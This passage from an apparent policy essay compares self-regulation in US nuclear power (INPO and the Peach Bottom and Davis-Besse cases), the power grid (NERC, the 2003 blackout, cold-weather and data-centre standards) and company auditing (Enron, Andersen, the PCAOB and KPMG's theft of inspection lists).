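The oil spill commission reports that by about 2010 INPO was evaluating each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. Each team had about 20 members. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest were employees of other utilities who joined for a single visit. They spent two weeks studying the plant's data and two weeks on site, where they watched people at work and operators in simulator exercises. Writing the report and reviewing it with INPO's president took up to two more weeks. INPO avoids checklists because it thinks they teach plant staff merely to satisfy the list.

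The evaluators' notes normally stay private. But Austin (1988), then president of the Philadelphia Electric Company, sent the NRC a bundle of them from the company's Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. In the notes from April 1986, a shift supervisor says that paperwork keeps him in the control room, so he seldom helps operators elsewhere in the plant. In another entry, a technical adviser walks up behind the man operating a running reactor and kicks him behind the knee, making his legs buckle. The observer added that two supervisors saw this and said nothing to the adviser.

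INPO gives each plant a grade from 1, the best, to 5. About 40 per cent of plants received a 1, slightly more received a 2, and 10 to 15 per cent received a 3 or 4. INPO had not given a 5 since the late 1980s. It shows the full assessment only to the utility's chief executive and the site's managers. Other plants can read the lessons on a private website, with the inspected plant's name removed. INPO also meets the NRC four times a year to discuss trends, and notifies it of serious problems at individual plants.

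The chief executives meet once a year, usually in November. In a private room, INPO's president shows them the grade of every plant (there were 26 chief executives around 2010). Anyone whose plant has a 4 must explain why on the spot. One chief executive said this got "the whole top level of the utility industry focused on the poor performer". At the dinner, INPO names only the plants that earned a 1, the best grade. The private meeting comes close to accountability in Bovens's sense, but the executives explain themselves only to INPO and other heads of nuclear utilities.

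Insurance adds a financial penalty for poor grades. Utilities insure their plants against damage and lost power through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual company. NEIL can inspect INPO's grades at least once a year, and it charges lower premiums to plants with good grades. A utility that left INPO would have to show NEIL that it had arranged equally thorough oversight, and the oil spill commission found that none had ever tried. INPO membership is therefore legally voluntary but nearly compulsory in practice, as NASD membership was before 1983.

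The utilities pay INPO according to how many reactors they own. Its 2010 budget of $99 million paid for about 400 staff at salaries that matched the industry's. Its board consists of senior industry executives, with no equivalent of FINRA's public governors. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has asked whether an inspector funded by the industry can be impartial.

### Peach Bottom

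In January 1985, after its fourth evaluation of Peach Bottom, INPO warned Philadelphia Electric's two top executives of a "pervasive unwillingness" among managers to confront poor work. It brought the next evaluation forward, and in January 1986 it gave the plant a rating of 5. The team had listed 431 deficiencies, 141 of them in how people did their jobs, according to the papers Austin forwarded. Of the 44 plants INPO had evaluated since its previous visit, only three others had done as badly. The company's managers spent much of their meeting with INPO disputing four or five of the deficiencies. Zack Pate, INPO's president, wrote to the company's chief executive that its staff were using their experience to defend the status quo. The chief executive replied that Pate had misread the meeting, and promised to improve the plant.

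Peach Bottom also ignored some of what INPO sent it, and INPO could not make anybody read its reports. In December 1983, INPO warned the whole industry about mistakes with control rods, which regulate the nuclear reaction. An engineer at Peach Bottom struck a follow-up report off the operators' required reading, and in March 1986 operators there made an error with the rods. INPO's reviewer thought the plant's training covered the subject and did not blame the training for the error.

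The NRC was worried too. In June 1986 it fined the company $200,000 for violations that suggested a "generally complacent attitude" among operators. The NRC's most senior official wrote to the company's chief executive, and its chairman later met him in private. That October INPO found some improvement and raised the grade to a 4.

Operators were falling asleep on the night shift at about the time of INPO's visit, but INPO's inspectors did not discover it. The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Plant Ordered Closed* reported that the sleeping had gone on for at least five months when the NRC closed the plant on 31 March 1987. In late 1986 the company had hired six General Electric engineers to sit with the shifts and make the operators more professional. The engineers complained to management about what they saw and, when that had no effect, went to the NRC.

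The oil spill commission writes that INPO's concerns prompted the shutdown, but the regulator's own documents suggest that the tip did. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987) says its regional office received the tip on 24 March and a week later gave the company 36 hours to shut down the one reactor that was running. Stello (1988), in *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company*, likewise says the NRC issued the order after investigators confirmed reports of sleeping operators and an unattended control room. INPO's warnings may have made the NRC more willing to believe the engineers, but in more than two years those warnings had not led to the plant's closure.

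INPO had much more influence after the reactors were shut down. It assembled a panel of executives from other utilities to advise on the company's recovery. In August 1987 it told a committee of the company's board that the recovery plan blamed the operators for failures that began at headquarters. In September it evaluated the plant again and returned its rating to 5. The company at first refused to let INPO read the interviews from its internal investigation, and relented only after Pate insisted. Witnesses had described "rubber band fights" among the operators and a time when everyone in the control room was asleep.

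Pate then wrote to the board on 11 January 1988. He called the operators' conduct "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" and said the company seemed to have held nobody at headquarters responsible. He also asked the company to give copies of the letter to its insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC. Austin sent it to the NRC on 29 January and accepted full responsibility on behalf of the company's senior management. He resigned five days later, after the criticism had become public, according to testimony by the campaign group TMIA (2019).

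INPO deserves credit for tracing the trouble to the company's leadership while the company was still blaming the plant. Unlike the NASD in the early 1990s, it also eventually confronted a prominent member. But its private sanctions had failed. The oil spill commission says a grade of 5 triggers a shutdown, yet Peach Bottom got a 5 in January 1986 and the NRC had to close it nearly 15 months later. Insurance had not worked either, although the company had agreed in 1984 to let the insurer NEIL see INPO's evaluations.

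Enforcement came from the state. The shutdown cost the company about $250 million, including its share of a $1.25 million fine, then the largest in the NRC's history, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*. The NRC also proposed fines of $500 to $1,000 for 33 current and former operators, its first against individuals, as the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Operators Slept on Job; Fine of $1.25 Million Proposed* reported. Trout regards INPO as unusually effective self-regulation, but notes that the threat of losing a licence or facing more regulation backs it. At Peach Bottom, executives seem to have lost their jobs over the industry's criticism only after the NRC had closed the plant.

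### How much of the improvement was INPO's

American reactors have become much more reliable since 1979. The oil spill commission reports that automatic emergency shutdowns became significantly rarer, and that the rate of what it calls collective radiation accidents fell to about a sixth of its level in the 1980s. According to federal energy statistics, the average reactor's capacity factor (its output as a share of the maximum possible) was about 56 per cent in 1980, 66 per cent in 1990 and 88 per cent in 2000.

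It is hard to say how much of this INPO caused. Every utility joined, so there are no non-members to compare them with. The NRC tightened its rules and inspections after the same accident. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* credits earlier protest movements, whose members learned enough engineering to find faults in particular plants. Operators also gained experience as the reactors aged.

Market reform is another possible cause, but it can explain only part of the increase in capacity factors. From the late 1990s many states opened their electricity markets to competition, which gave owners a more direct reason to keep their reactors running. By then, capacity factors had already been rising for about a decade. INPO probably helped by spreading lessons between companies that had previously kept to themselves. I would not put a number on its share or treat the whole improvement as proof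 that peer review works.

A high capacity factor is also an imperfect measure of safety, because an owner can raise it by putting off inspections.

### The hole in the reactor at Davis-Besse

On 5 March 2002, workers repairing cracks at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered by chance that boric acid had eaten through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, which was more than six inches thick. The cavity had a surface area of 20 to 30 square inches, according to *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*. Only a thin stainless-steel lining, which was not designed to hold the reactor's pressure, still contained it there.

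*Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation* recounts how the industry considered this danger in 1993 and concluded that serious corrosion was unlikely, because a plant would notice the leaks first. The NRC agreed. If INPO kept to its usual cycle, it evaluated Davis-Besse several times between then and 2002. It had given no plant a 5, its lowest rating, since the late 1980s, so Davis-Besse had not received one. Inspectors from other utilities know what to look for, but they also tend to share the industry's assumptions about what can safely be ignored. Nasdaq's market makers similarly failed to see the problem with their pricing convention.

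The NRC did no better. One of its inspectors saw evidence of rust and boric acid on the lid during a refuelling in 2000. *Davis-Besse*, a presentation by the campaign group Nuclear Information and Resource Service, criticised the agency for abandoning an order that would have shut the plant for a safety inspection. The Davis-Besse case is therefore poor evidence that a state regulator would outperform a private one.

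The NRC then appointed a task force of staff who had not overseen the plant. It made 51 recommendations, and the NRC's senior managers endorsed all but two. The campaigners put their criticisms to the commission itself. INPO, however, had no comparable duty to explain to the public what its evaluators had missed, and its confidentiality makes it hard for outsiders to find out.

### Secrecy and candour

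The Critical Mass Energy Project, a group that campaigned on nuclear safety, spent a decade trying to see INPO's work. Like FINRA, INPO is not subject to freedom-of-information law, so the law covered its documents only if it gave them to the government. In reply to a request from the group, the NRC (1982) confirmed that it held INPO reports on significant events at power plants, received under an agreement with INPO. The group sued the NRC in 1984, and INPO joined the case on the NRC's side (*Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC*, Jackson, 1990).

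The trial court twice ruled for secrecy and an appeals court twice reversed it. In the second round, the trial court accepted that disclosure would create "antagonism" and make the NRC less effective, according to the Department of Justice's *FOIA Update* (1991). The full appeals court then ruled for the NRC on 21 August 1992. According to ELR's *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), a law reporter's summary, INPO had compiled the reports from candid comments by plant employees. The court held that an agency may withhold commercial information if a company supplied it voluntarily and would not customarily release it. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 1993.

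Until then, the Department of Justice explains, courts had asked whether disclosure would make such information harder for the government to obtain or would harm the company's competitive position. Under the new rule, agencies no longer had to show either when a company had volunteered the information. An agency could therefore keep a safety report secret more easily if it had requested the report than if it had required it, so cooperation between regulator and industry left the public with less information. In 2019 the Supreme Court dropped the competitive-harm test, which narrowed the gap by making companies' compulsory submissions easier to withhold too.

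INPO defends its secrecy by arguing that people admit mistakes more freely when no reporter or prosecutor will read what they say. The notes from Peach Bottom partly support this. One supervisor told the evaluators that staff often did not perform several of the duties in his own written procedures. He might well have kept this from an NRC inspector, whose agency could fine him.

But confidentiality did not produce the most important admission, that operators were sleeping on duty. INPO seems to have learned of this only after the NRC had acted, and the contractors who reported it chose to go to a public agency. The company's leaders were not candid in private either. They kept disputing INPO's findings and at first withheld the interviews. Pate's harshest criticism had its full effect once it reached the NRC and the press. Two years of confidential letters had not removed the executives,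 though publicity does not fully explain their departure, because the shutdown had already weakened them.

In January 1986 the heads of other utilities could learn that INPO rated Peach Bottom among the worst plants in the country, but INPO would not tell the people who lived near the plant and bore the risk. Those residents therefore could not use the grade to question the company, press the NRC to act sooner or ask whether INPO was being too patient.

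INPO could protect its witnesses by keeping interviews and field notes confidential, and still publish each plant's grade with a short account of the reasons. The best objection is that companies would fight harder over a public grade. Philadelphia Electric's managers already contested details in a closed meeting, and they might have brought lawyers if their share price had been at stake. Evaluators might then soften their grades to avoid a dispute. Delaying publication to give plants time to correct their faults would reduce this risk, but it would also leave people living nearby uninformed for longer.

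INPO's secrecy is easier to defend because the NRC inspects the same plants, can close them, and must account publicly for its own failures. Without such a regulator, an AI body that kept its audit reports confidential, as in Google's 2026 plan, would ask the public to trust findings that no outsider could check.

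## The North American power grid: from voluntary standards to binding ones

For almost four decades the power grid's self-regulator had weaker backing than INPO, because no agency could punish a utility for ignoring its rules. Utilities founded what is now the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) in 1968, three years after a blackout cut off power to about 30 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario. It wrote standards for running the high-voltage network and relied on peer pressure to get utilities to follow them. The utilities had good reason to watch one another, since a mistake by one can black out its neighbours within minutes.

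### The 2003 blackout

Peer pressure did not prevent the blackout of 14 August 2003. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003), the blackout began shortly after 4 p.m. and affected an area with about 50 million people in eight states and Ontario. Some American customers waited days for power, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week.

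The Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) traced the start of the blackout to FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility. Its alarm software had failed that afternoon without its operators realising. Three of its high-voltage lines then sagged into trees that the company had not cut back, and the load shifted to other lines until they failed too. FirstEnergy violated NERC's standards by failing to return its system to a safe state within 30 minutes of losing a major line and failing to warn its neighbours of the emergency. Its operators also lacked adequate training, and the regional coordinator that should have spotted the trouble was working partly from out-of-date data.

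NERC could identify these violations but could not fine anyone for them. The task force called for mandatory standards with penalties and government oversight. It also wanted regulators to approve NERC's funding so that NERC would be independent of the companies it oversaw, according to Knowledge Problem's *Final Blackout Report Released Today*. An earlier Department of Energy task force had recommended binding standards in 1998, and a House bill in the 2001–02 U.S. Congress would have enacted them. Congress finally did so in the Energy Policy Act of August 2005, two years after the blackout.

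### From industry draft to federal law

The 2005 law, now section 824o of title 16 of the U.S. Code, directed the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate electricity, to certify one organisation to write and enforce reliability standards. FERC chose NERC in 2006 and approved 83 of NERC's 107 proposed standards in *Mandatory Reliability Standards for the Bulk-Power System* (2007). The approved standards became enforceable that June.

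Congress also required the organisation to be independent of the companies that own, run and use the grid, while giving them a fair part in choosing its directors. It must consult the public, balance interests and spread its costs fairly among electricity customers. NERC's board therefore consists of independent trustees and its chief executive and, unlike FINRA's, reserves no seats for industry. The industry influences NERC mainly by drafting standards and voting on them.

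A standard passes through these stages:

1. Anyone can propose one. If a NERC committee agrees, it appoints a drafting team, made up largely of industry engineers.
2. The team publishes a draft for comment.
3. Registered voters hold a ballot. They belong to ten segments, such as transmission owners, generators, small customers and government bodies, and a company and its affiliates get one vote in each segment they qualify for. NERC weights the result by segment, so the most crowded segment cannot simply outvote the rest. A draft needs two-thirds to pass.
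4. NERC's board decides whether to adopt it.
5. FERC approves the standard if it is "just, reasonable, not unduly discriminatory or preferential, and in the public interest". Otherwise it must remand the standard, which means sending it back to NERC.

NERC delegates most audits and investigations to six regional bodies. A company can contest an alleged violation at a hearing and then appeal within NERC. NERC must file any penalty with FERC, and the penalty cannot take effect for at least 31 days. FERC can review the penalty at the company's request or on its own initiative, and may uphold, change or cancel it. The last appeal is to a federal court. FERC can also prosecute a violation itself, even if NERC has been lenient.

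These changes gave the standards a legitimacy they had lacked in 2003. Voters elect the president, who nominates FERC's commissioners, and the Senate, which confirms them. The commissioners must test each standard against a public-interest requirement set by Congress. State governors can also petition for a regional body to advise FERC and NERC. A household in Ohio still has little practical influence over a rule on tree-cutting, but officials who answer to elected politicians can now reject a weak rule, and utilities that break an approved one can be fined.

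### FERC can order a standard but cannot write one

FERC may order NERC to submit a standard that "addresses a specific matter". It cannot write the standard or edit NERC's draft, whereas the SEC can amend FINRA's rules itself. If FERC remands a draft, the old standard stays in force, or there is no standard if the subject is new. FERC therefore often approves a standard it considers too weak and orders NERC to improve it later.

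A dispute described in FERC's *Order Denying Rehearing, Denying Clarification, Denying Reconsideration* (2010) showed the limits of this power. In 2007 FERC had told NERC to make owners identify the component that limited how much power each facility could carry and, for critical facilities, work out how much more the facility could carry without that limit. Some companies objected that this would help electricity traders more than it would help reliability. FERC answered that operators make better decisions when they know where the weak points are, and nobody asked for a rehearing.

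A drafting team added the requirement, and in November 2008 the draft passed its first ballot with 70.01 per cent support. The rules required a second vote because some opponents had submitted comments. In that vote, held in December, support fell to 57.37 per cent, and the project ended. Companies that would have been subject to a federal order had in effect voted it down, and FERC's commissioners had no draft to rule on. NERC started again with a draft that omitted the requirement.

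In March 2010 FERC ordered NERC to change its procedures so that a ballot could not block a response to a directive. NERC and the industry's trade associations objected that FERC was trying to dictate the content of standards. FERC replied that NERC could propose a different solution that worked as well, but could not consider an order and do nothing. *When Should the FERC Defer to the NERC*, an *Energy Law Journal* article from that year, describes FERC proposing to overturn one of NERC's interpretations and finding that NERC had carried out directives slowly or not at all.

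NERC then adopted a rule that lets its board send FERC a standard despite a failed ballot, if FERC has ordered one. The board used this power in 2024 for a standard on how solar and wind plants respond to disturbances. The 2005 law lets FERC take any "necessary or appropriate" action against NERC to enforce its orders, so Thomas goes too far in writing that FERC cannot impose consequences when NERC responds inadequately. However, FERC cannot replace a bad draft with its own text.

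The grid's extension into Canada justifies this limit better than the industry's expertise does. Canadian provinces apply many of NERC's standards, and a province can more easily accept rules from a body in which Canadians vote than from a US agency. The Canadian Electricity Association warned in 2010 that FERC's demands could make it harder for NERC to operate in Canada.

But even with the board's override, companies vote on most drafts before any public official can approve them. Anyone may comment, but most voting segments represent electricity businesses, and a draft needs two-thirds of the weighted vote to pass the ballot. The drafting team therefore has a reason to leave out anything that might be voted down, so the industry's vote affects even the standards that pass easily. Concessions made before the first draft leave little public trace.

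### Metcalf and the Texas freeze

Two threats to the grid, gunfire and cold, show how much NERC's speed depends on its supervisor.

| | Physical attack | Extreme cold |
|---|---|---|
| First warning | Metcalf, California, April 2013 | Texas and the Southwest, February 2011 |
| Customers who lost power | Almost none | About 4.4 million |
| FERC orders a first standard | March 2014 | No order before the 2021 storm |
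| NERC submits it | May 2014 | June 2021 |
| FERC approves it | November 2014 | August 2021 |
| Standard takes effect | October 2015 | April 2023 |

Early on 16 April 2013, attackers cut telephone cables near the Metcalf substation outside San Jose and fired more than 100 rifle bullets at it. They disabled 17 transformers, which change the voltage of electricity, and caused about $15 million of damage. The utility rerouted power and avoided a major blackout. FERC ordered NERC to propose physical security standards almost eleven months later, soon after a *Wall Street Journal* report and pressure from senators had made the attack a national issue. NERC filed its proposal in 77 days, within the 90-day deadline.

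NERC could draft the standard quickly partly because the standard required few specific measures. Owners had to identify substations whose loss could destabilise the grid, have another organisation check the list, and write a security plan for each site, but they chose the protective measures themselves. The draft covered only sites whose loss could cause "widespread" instability. FERC approved it but ordered NERC to remove the word "widespread".

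The standard also did not cover most substations. In December 2022 gunfire at two substations in Moore County, North Carolina, cut power to about 45,000 customers. FERC asked NERC whether the standard should cover more sites, and NERC advised against it in April 2023. A board agenda from NERC (2026) lists a new version of the standard for adoption, twelve years after the first.

Cold weather had already done far more harm before the Metcalf attack. In February 2011 more than 200 generating units in Texas and the Southwest failed, lost output or could not start. FERC and NERC staff investigated and recommended that owners protect their plants against freezing, much as Texas regulators had after a freeze in 1989. NERC responded to the 2011 recommendation with a voluntary guideline. Another cold spell in January 2018 led staff to recommend a mandatory standard, which NERC was still drafting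 when a much worse storm hit.

In February 2021 so many Texas power plants failed that the grid operator ordered blackouts to prevent the whole system from collapsing. More than 4.5 million people lost power, some for as long as four days. The state health department counted 246 deaths, many of them from hypothermia, and some independent estimates are much higher. Federal investigators found that freezing equipment caused about 44 per cent of the unplanned generator failures and fuel problems another 31 per cent. Most of the units that froze did so at temperatures their owners had said they could withstand. A binding standard would have dealt with the largest single cause of the failures. It would not have prevented every death, because wells and pipelines that supplied the plants with gas also froze, and NERC does not regulate them.

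Texas passed its own winterisation law that June. NERC's first cold-weather standard did not take effect until April 2023, after another storm had caused blackouts in the Southeast. It mainly required plans and training, so NERC then wrote a stricter standard for the equipment. FERC approved the first version of this stricter standard in February 2023, but objected that owners could exempt a plant on loosely defined technical, commercial or operational grounds. It approved the second version in its *Order Approving Extreme Cold Weather Reliability Standard EOP-012-2 and Directing Modification* (2024), and again ordered NERC to tighten the exemption. A third version followed in 2025. If FERC had been able to edit the text itself, it might have fixed the exemption in 2023.

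FERC was also partly responsible for the delay. It could have ordered a cold-weather standard in 2011, as it later did for physical security, but chose not to. Cost probably mattered too, since protecting hundreds of power plants costs their owners more than writing security plans for a limited number of substations. But the amount of harm clearly did not determine which problem was addressed first. The freeze cut off power to millions and led only to a guideline, whereas a federal deadline followed within a year of the attack, which left almost nobody without power.

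### Large fines and missing names

The 2005 law allows fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation, and inflation adjustments have since raised that limit above $1.5 million. Actual fines are usually far smaller. Most violations pose little risk, and NERC closes many of them without a fine once the company has corrected the problem. Under the law, the size of a penalty must depend partly on how promptly the company did so.

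The largest penalty under the standards is $25 million, which Florida Power & Light agreed to pay in a 2009 joint settlement with FERC and NERC over a Florida blackout the year before. The largest in a case that NERC brought alone is $10 million, in January 2019, for 127 violations of its security standards, 13 of which NERC rated as serious risks to the grid. NERC did not name the company, but press reports identified it as Duke Energy, one of the country's biggest utilities. The fine shows that NERC will punish a powerful member, though it was less than 0.1 per cent of Duke's annual revenue.

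For years NERC withheld the names of companies that broke its cybersecurity rules, saying that attackers could use them to choose targets. Campaigners filed freedom-of-information requests with FERC, arguing that customers and state regulators should know which utilities were careless. In August 2019 FERC and NERC staff proposed, as a compromise, to publish the company's name, the standards it had broken and the fine, but keep the technical details secret. Utilities objected, and in September 2020 the staff decided instead to keep the entire filings confidential, so the public now sees less than before the dispute.

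The security argument for withholding a company's name is strong until the company fixes the weakness. After that it is much weaker, because NERC could publish the name with little risk. FERC sees every case, so NERC does account to its supervisor for these penalties. But outsiders cannot check whether NERC treats large and small utilities alike, whereas they can at least attempt that comparison with FINRA's published cases.

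### Standards for data centres

The newest standards concern the data centres that train and run AI models. When the voltage on the grid dips, a data centre may switch to its own backup power to protect its computers. If many switch at once, the grid suddenly has far more electricity than it needs, which can damage equipment or cause power stations to shut down. Howland (2026), in *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements*, reported that data centres in Northern Virginia disconnected from the grid on 22 July 2026, removing 3.8 gigawatts of demand, roughly the output of four nuclear reactors. It was the largest such event in the history of PJM, the region's grid operator.

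An alert that NERC (2026) scheduled for publication in May set out seven "essential actions" for grid companies, such as collecting better data on how these loads behave. NERC had already promised to submit binding standards by the end of the year. On 16 July, in *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026), FERC ordered NERC to keep that promise, because it wanted "greater certainty than provided by voluntary timelines". FERC left the content of the standards to NERC.

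NERC's *Standards Announcement Project 2026-02 Computational Loads* (2026) opened the draft standards to 30 days of comment, with a first ballot in September. The drafts cover how data centres connect to the grid, what information they share with its operators, and how their protective equipment works with the grid's own. They passed the final ballot in October. Patel (2026), in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, reported that NERC submitted its proposal to FERC in November, only eight months after a NERC committee authorised work on it. The standards will bind data centres only if FERC approves them.

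The proposal became narrower before the final ballot. Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments* describes an April draft that covered sites using 20 megawatts or more. *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026) reports that the final ballot version started at 50 megawatts. The rules would not cover sites between 20 and 50 megawatts, even though many of them disconnecting at once could still disturb the grid.

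FERC's deadline and the incident in Virginia help explain the speed, but the distribution of the burden may also have mattered. The National Law Review notes that the order may be FERC's first attempt to place reliability duties directly on a class of electricity customers. The utilities that voted down FERC's directive in 2008 would have had to carry it out themselves. In 2026 much of the new work would fall on data-centre owners, while the utilities that dominate the ballot would gain a more stable grid. Large customers have only one of the ballot's ten segments.

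## US company auditors: peer review, Enron and the board that replaced it

### Accountants reviewing accountants

After the 2003 blackout, Congress gave the power industry's self-regulator legal force. In 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed, it had instead handed oversight of auditors to a new body that auditors did not run. Since the 1930s, federal law has required companies that sell shares to the public to have an independent auditor check their accounts every year. The audit is meant to protect investors, but the company chooses and pays the auditor.

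Self-regulation of auditors began in 1977, after the bankruptcy of the Penn Central railroad and a scandal over secret foreign bribes. Senator Lee Metcalf held hearings on whether the government should regulate auditors directly. To prevent legislation, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the profession's trade association, consulted the SEC and set up a self-regulatory scheme. Firms that audited public companies joined a special section of the AICPA and submitted to peer review, in which another accounting firm tested their quality controls. A Public Oversight Board (POB), whose members came from outside the profession, oversaw the scheme.

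Charles Bowsher, who later led FINRA's inquiry into Madoff and Stanford, chaired the POB from 1999. He told the Senate in March 2002 that the early reviews had brought real improvements at firms large and small. But he also recalled a 1978 warning by John Burton, a former chief accountant of the SEC, that people would come to see peer review as "mutual back scratching". The suspicion was reasonable, because a firm due for review hired its own reviewer, which would soon need a review itself. Reviewers also skipped any audit that was under investigation or in litigation, and these were the audits most likely to have gone wrong.

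In 2000 an expert panel that the POB had formed at the SEC's request proposed making the POB the client for every peer review. The AICPA refused, according to *The Accounting Profession* (2002), a report by Congress's auditor, the GAO. The panel also wanted the POB to set its own budget, but the POB's new charter capped that budget at $5.2 million. Bowsher testified that the AICPA section had previously cut off the POB's funding to restrict its work, and that the POB never finished its reviews of whether firms were staying independent of their clients.

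Discipline was even weaker. The profession's investigators could not issue subpoenas, and normally did not see the working papers of a disputed audit or interview the people who had done it. They suspended cases during lawsuits or government investigations, which often took years. The worst penalty the profession could impose was expulsion from the AICPA, since only state boards could revoke an accountant's licence. By contrast, a licensing agency and an insurer backed INPO's grades, even though the grades were confidential.

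### Andersen's clean review

Arthur Andersen, one of the Big Five accounting firms, audited Enron. Enron paid it about $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for consulting and other non-audit work. In November 2001 Enron admitted that it had overstated several years of profits, and on 2 December it filed for bankruptcy. About a month later, Andersen announced the result of its latest peer review. Deloitte & Touche, another Big Five firm, had found that Andersen's controls gave reasonable assurance that its audits met professional standards.

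Peer reviewers tested only a sample of audits, so Deloitte's verdict did not mean that the Enron audit was sound. The verdict could even have been right about Andersen's average audit. But in June 2001 Andersen had paid $7 million to settle SEC charges over its audits of Waste Management, another company that had inflated its profits. Investors could learn very little about the risk they faced from a review that Andersen could pass despite both cases.

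On 17 January 2002 Harvey Pitt, the SEC's chairman, outlined a new private body to oversee auditors. He had worked out the plan in private talks with the AICPA and the Big Five, without the POB, which had repeatedly been told it would be consulted. Three days later the POB voted to disband. Bowsher compared this to an auditor resigning over a fundamental disagreement with a client, and said staying on would have misled the public into thinking someone was overseeing the profession. The POB closed on 1 May, according to the Public Oversight Board's *POB Annual Report* (2002).

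That month GAO told Congress that the self-regulatory system was "broken" and that the SEC's oversight had fallen short too. In June the telecoms company WorldCom, another Andersen client, revealed that it had hidden $3.8 billion of costs. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act the next month, by 423 votes to 3 in the House and 99 to 0 in the Senate. The act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB).

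A jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice by destroying Enron documents, and it stopped auditing public companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm. Andersen's rivals suffered from the loss of trust in auditing, but they also took over its clients. Nuclear operators could not expect a similar gain from an accident at a competitor's plant, which may be one reason they were harder on one another.

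### A private regulator without members

| | Before 2002 | Under the PCAOB |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the overseers | The POB, from a nominating committee's list | The SEC |
| Who pays | Audit firms, through dues they controlled | Mostly listed companies, through compulsory fees |
| Who inspects | Another audit firm, hired by the firm under review | The PCAOB's full-time staff |
| What the public sees | A short and uninformative report | A report on every inspection of a firm that audits public companies, with some findings withheld |
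| Penalties | Corrective measures or expulsion | Fines, suspension or a ban from auditing public companies |

The PCAOB inspects a firm every year if it audits more than 100 public companies, and at least once every three years otherwise. Its reports describe faulty audits without naming the client. Criticisms of a firm's general quality controls stay private if the firm fixes the problems within a year, a compromise between INPO's secrecy and full publication. A firm has 30 days to dispute a draft report with the board, and can then ask the SEC to review the findings.

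The PCAOB answers to the SEC rather than to audit firms, so it isn't a self-regulator in the strict sense, though people often call it one. It has no members, and audit firms neither elect its board nor vote on its standards. No more than two of its five board members may be accountants. The SEC approves its standards and budget, hears appeals against its penalties and, since the Supreme Court's 2010 decision in *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB*, can remove its board members at will. Because the PCAOB is legally a private nonprofit corporation, it can pay more than the civil service and does not depend on Congress for its annual budget. Its record is therefore evidence about a state-controlled regulator with private funding, and only weak evidence about whether an industry can govern itself.

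The audit firms cannot cut off that money as they cut off the POB's. Thomson Reuters' *SEC Approves PCAOB’s 2026 Budget with Major Cuts to Spending* (2026) puts the year's main fee at $306 million, of which listed companies pay $280.3 million and brokers pay the rest.

Appointment by a public agency caused trouble from the start. GAO's *Securities and Exchange Commission* (2002) found that the SEC voted on the first board's members on 25 October 2002, before anyone had finished vetting the candidates. The first chairman, the former FBI director William Webster, resigned within weeks, after reports that he had headed the audit committee of a company accused of fraud. The SEC's chairman, Harvey Pitt, also resigned.

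### How KPMG got the inspection list

Inspectors learn more from an audit if the firm doesn't know in advance that they will inspect it. In 2015 KPMG, which had been doing badly in inspections, hired a PCAOB inspector named Brian Sweet. He brought a confidential list of the KPMG audits the PCAOB planned to inspect that year, and senior partners asked him for it. Jeffrey Wada, who still worked at the PCAOB and was hoping for a job at KPMG, passed later lists to Cynthia Holder, another former inspector whom KPMG had hired.

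KPMG used the 2016 list to review audits it had already finished and improve the paperwork before the inspectors arrived. The scheme ended in early 2017, when someone inside the firm reported it. KPMG informed the regulators and dismissed several partners. In 2019 it paid $50 million to settle with the SEC and admitted the facts of both the scheme and separate cheating by its staff on training exams.

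This shows how hiring can compromise an independent regulator, though it does not fully meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture. Senior people at KPMG clearly intended to defeat the inspections, but the PCAOB did not soften its policy towards the firm. The prospect of a job at KPMG was enough to corrupt one employee, even though the PCAOB paid well by public-sector standards. A waiting period before inspectors could join a firm they had inspected would reduce the temptation. It would also deter some recruits, and the PCAOB needs people who know how large audits work, most of whom have worked for the large firms.

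The affair also makes inspection results a less reliable measure of audit quality. A firm that knows which audits will be inspected can tidy those up and raise its score without improving the others.

### Whether inspection improved audits

The best evidence that inspection works comes from comparing auditors who faced it with auditors who did not. Phillip Lamoreaux's *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016) makes this comparison, which was possible because some governments, including China's, refused to let the PCAOB inspect local firms that audited US-listed companies. Auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might go out of business and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating profits. Lamoreaux found no such differences before inspections began. But other differences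 between the countries that allowed inspections and those that refused them may have changed over the same years.

Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (2020), compared American companies that came under the new regime at different times, depending on their auditor and when their financial year ended. Share prices reacted more strongly to unexpected profits after inspections started, which suggests that investors found the figures more believable. However, this measures investors' trust, which may be misplaced.

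Some of the improvement may have come from weak auditors leaving. *The Effect of SOX on Small Auditor Exits and Audit Quality* (DeFond and Lennox, 2011) found that more than 600 small firms stopped auditing public companies after the reforms, and that they had been worse on average than those that stayed. Their clients' new auditors were more likely to warn that the clients might not survive. None of these studies can show how many frauds the PCAOB prevented, and Sarbanes-Oxley also changed much else, including the penalties for executives who sign false accounts.

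The PCAOB's own figures are harder to interpret. Its most-watched measure is the share of inspected audits in which the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give the rates for the six largest firms:

| Share of inspected audits with a serious deficiency | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
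| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| Ernst & Young | 37% | 28% | 5% |
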